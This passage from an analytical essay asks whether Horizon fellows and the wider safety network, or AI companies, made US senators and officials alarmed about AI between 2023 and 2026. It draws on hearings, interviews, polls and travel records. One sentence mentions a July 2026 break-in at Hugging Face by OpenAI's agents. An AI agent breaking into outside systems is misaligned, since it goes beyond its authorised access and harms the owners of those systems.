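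Either influence might also have been enough without the other. Suppose alarm is 10% with neither, 30% with fellows or briefings alone, and 32% with both. Removing either one lowers alarm by only 2 points, so each looks unimportant, although either alone would have raised it by 20 points. Warnings about bioweapons in 2023 may have worked this way, since Matheny, Amodei and Alstott all gave the Senate similar ones within five months.

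The fourth premise of the rival explanation is that the network changed officials' minds more than the companies did. Whether it did may therefore have no single answer, but narrower questions do. Someone deciding whether to restrict fellowships needs to know how alarmed officials would be if there were no fellows and everything else stayed the same. In the first example, the answer is 20% instead of 40%, regardless of the original order of events.

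### Alarm among officials from 2023 to 2026

If fellows make officials more afraid of AI, that fear should grow as more fellows are placed. Horizon has placed most of its fellows since 2023, yet several lawmakers sounded calmer in 2024. That spring, Schumer published a bipartisan report on AI policy with his three lieutenants, Rounds, Heinrich and Todd Young, who had all hosted a Horizon fellow the previous autumn. The report largely sidestepped the threat to human existence, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney was one of the few lawmakers still pressing for restrictions.

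This rules out only the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which alarm rises in step with the number of fellows. The first few fellows may have mattered most, at a time when hardly anyone else in Congress could explain the technology. Later fellows may have slowed a decline in alarm that lobbying by IBM and Meta had started.

The simplest version of the company explanation fits better here, because OpenAI's message changed too. Sam Altman proposed licences to the Senate in 2023, but in 2025 he called it "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. By then the senators were also talking more about building AI than about restricting it. We would expect this if they had taken their fears from executives. But the senators may have influenced Altman instead. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing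 his business and fitting in with the new mood.

Alarm rose again in 2026, under an administration whose officials attacked effective altruism by name. Vice President JD Vance became worried about cyberattacks after a briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model. So officials can become alarmed even when the network is out of favour with those in power. This is weaker evidence about 2023, when no developer could show the White House a model like Mythos, and advocates and companies both had to rely mainly on predictions.

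Public opinion may have increased both officials' urgency about AI and political spending on it in 2026. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described Americans' growing discomfort about what AI would do to jobs, energy bills and society. Pressure from voters gives members of Congress a reason to sound worried and gives campaign groups and companies a reason to spend more. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June.

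By September, 63% of Americans in a Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Nolan and Forlini observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism. Voters evidently weren't taking their views on AI from the White House, but the poll doesn't show whether they got them from advocates, executives or the news.

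Incidents can also be a common cause, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have been. To find out whether advocates added to officials' urgency, we would have to compare officials who had heard from advocates with officials who had only read about the break-in.

However, researchers have to be careful about subtracting the effect of public opinion. If campaigners frightened voters, who then frightened senators, public opinion is part of the campaigners' influence, and subtracting it would hide the effect researchers are looking for. The content of a senator's fears can help show where they came from. Worries about electricity prices and layoffs probably came from constituents, while worries about synthetic smallpox probably came from somewhere else.

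### Tracing arguments from one text to another

Another method works like detecting plagiarism. A researcher looks for an unusual phrase, number or mistake in an official's remarks and then tries to find out who used it first. The more unusual the detail, the less likely it is that two people came up with it independently.

For example, Hassan said at the September 2023 hearing that an AI researcher had told senators the week before how his team got Meta's AI to give instructions for a biological weapon, with $800 and a few hours of work. The source was very likely Tristan Harris or Aza Raskin, the two leaders of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group better known for criticising social media. According to the group's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), both spoke at the closed forum and criticised Meta's model in front of Mark Zuckerberg.

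Senator Hassan repeated an advocate's example in public within a week, which is better evidence of influence than a general similarity between her fears and the network's. Still, she was already working on a plan for safer AI, and worried people tend to remember stories that support their worries.

A company executive's words can be just as easy to trace. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's own sentence about superhuman AI back to him. At the July hearing, where Amodei testified with two academics, Blumenthal told the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" for some of the worst biological dangers (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*). He used that timeline to argue that Congress had to act soon, so here we can see a senator taking a belief about how near the danger was from his witnesses. The Press Herald reported that Amodei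 had said AI could help create dangerous viruses in as little as two years. But Blumenthal credited several witnesses, and one of the academics, Stuart Russell, ran a centre that Open Philanthropy funded.

Romney's later policy proposals seem more likely than his fear to have come from the network. Alstott had told him that the government needed to oversee AI hardware, training and release. In 2024 Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of "hardware, development, and deployment" for the most advanced models, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. They also named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, three of which Alstott had named. Romney had admitted at the hearing that he did not understand these stages, so he or his staff probably learned them from Alstott or someone who shared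 his views.

The method fails when the shared phrase is common. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings held by Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She paired an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was already out of the bottle with Booker's remark that there was no way to put it back. Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and the executive spoke at the third, in September, so Booker can't have taken the metaphor from that testimony. Alstott also used it that September, and a campaigner used it when talking to Politico later that year.

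Leach's larger and more useful finding is that senators often adopted the witnesses' claims that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that America had to lead. Most of these witnesses came from the technology industry. Senators also sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman had said that AI systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but Blumenthal later described such uses with much less caution. The companies may have done as much to make senators hopeful as to make them afraid. However, Leach was looking for the industry's ideas about technology and progress, and did not measure how alarmed the senators were.

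Researchers can now use software to trace arguments through thousands of documents. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on federal AI policy. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies win by flooding regulators with technical material, at least in public comments.

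But a count of what people sent to regulators doesn't show what the regulators believed. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They left out more than 10,000 short comments, mostly from individuals, so their method would miss cases where ordinary people had alarmed an official.

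### What officials say persuaded them

The most direct method is to ask the officials, and some have volunteered an answer. According to Elkind's *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*, Rounds told the closed Senate forum in September 2023 that "recent advances in the most cutting-edge models" had shown how capable AI had become. This suggests the technology was a common cause. But the remark was about how capable AI was, not how dangerous, and Rounds was speaking to a room full of people who built it.

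Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, gave a similar answer in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Klein asked why the administration had done so little to restrain a technology that might transform the world within two or three years. Buchanan replied that it was consistent to "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming soon without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. He said the administration had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office.

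Buchanan says he looked at how fast AI was improving and drew his own conclusion, an account that, taken at face value, favours neither the network nor the companies. But either could have influenced which evidence he looked at. Developers knew the most about their own models, and Buchanan had come from the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy funded, where he could have learned to watch these trends long before he reached the White House. He may not know himself which influence mattered most.

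Buchanan also had reason to give this answer no matter who had persuaded him. Former officials like to say that they followed the evidence, and few would tell an interviewer that a lobbyist or a donor's think tank had frightened them. His answer is therefore about equally likely under either influence, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. It is better evidence that he thought the technology was near, which is half of what urgency means, than of how he came to think so.

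Later accounts may be less reliable still, because many former officials now work for the companies. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) identified more than 100 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. A former official now at Anthropic might be tempted to say that the company's warnings were convincing, or to play them down to avoid seeming captured. Interviews from 2023 are more useful, especially when the official named a source without being asked, as Romney did with his smallpox briefing.

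### Records that exist and records that are missing

Researchers can already use a good deal of material:

- Hearing transcripts and prepared statements give the exact order in which people spoke.
- Horizon and Open Philanthropy have published fellows' names and host offices, and Senate offices must report who pays an outside-funded aide.
- Lobbying disclosures name the companies and campaign groups that hired lobbyists.
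- Congressional travel disclosures list trips that outsiders paid for.
- Some participants have released what they told officials in private, including Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*.

The travel records are probably the least used of these. Moore (2025), in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, used them to report that staffers had taken sponsored trips in August 2025 that included Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that were lobbying against state AI rules. A researcher could check whether members of Congress spoke differently about AI after their aides returned, and they might well sound calmer, given what these companies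 wanted.

The most valuable records are missing. Schumer held the September 2023 forum behind closed doors (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*), so we have some of the speeches but no full transcript. Nobody has published the fellows' memos, the slides from Romney's smallpox briefing, RAND's drafts for the executive order, the minutes of Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives, or a list of the offices that wanted a Horizon fellow and did not get one.

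Some of these records may eventually become public. The public can request records from Biden's White House from January 2030, five years after he left office, though he can keep some closed for longer. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, and members own their office papers, so a historian who wants to know what Rounds's fellows told him will probably need Rounds's permission.

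Apparently nobody measured how worried each official was about AI before anyone tried to persuade them, and researchers can't go back and do this for 2023. For future fellows, researchers could ask senators and their aides a few questions about AI every year, before the fellows choose their offices, and ask the same questions again after the placements end.
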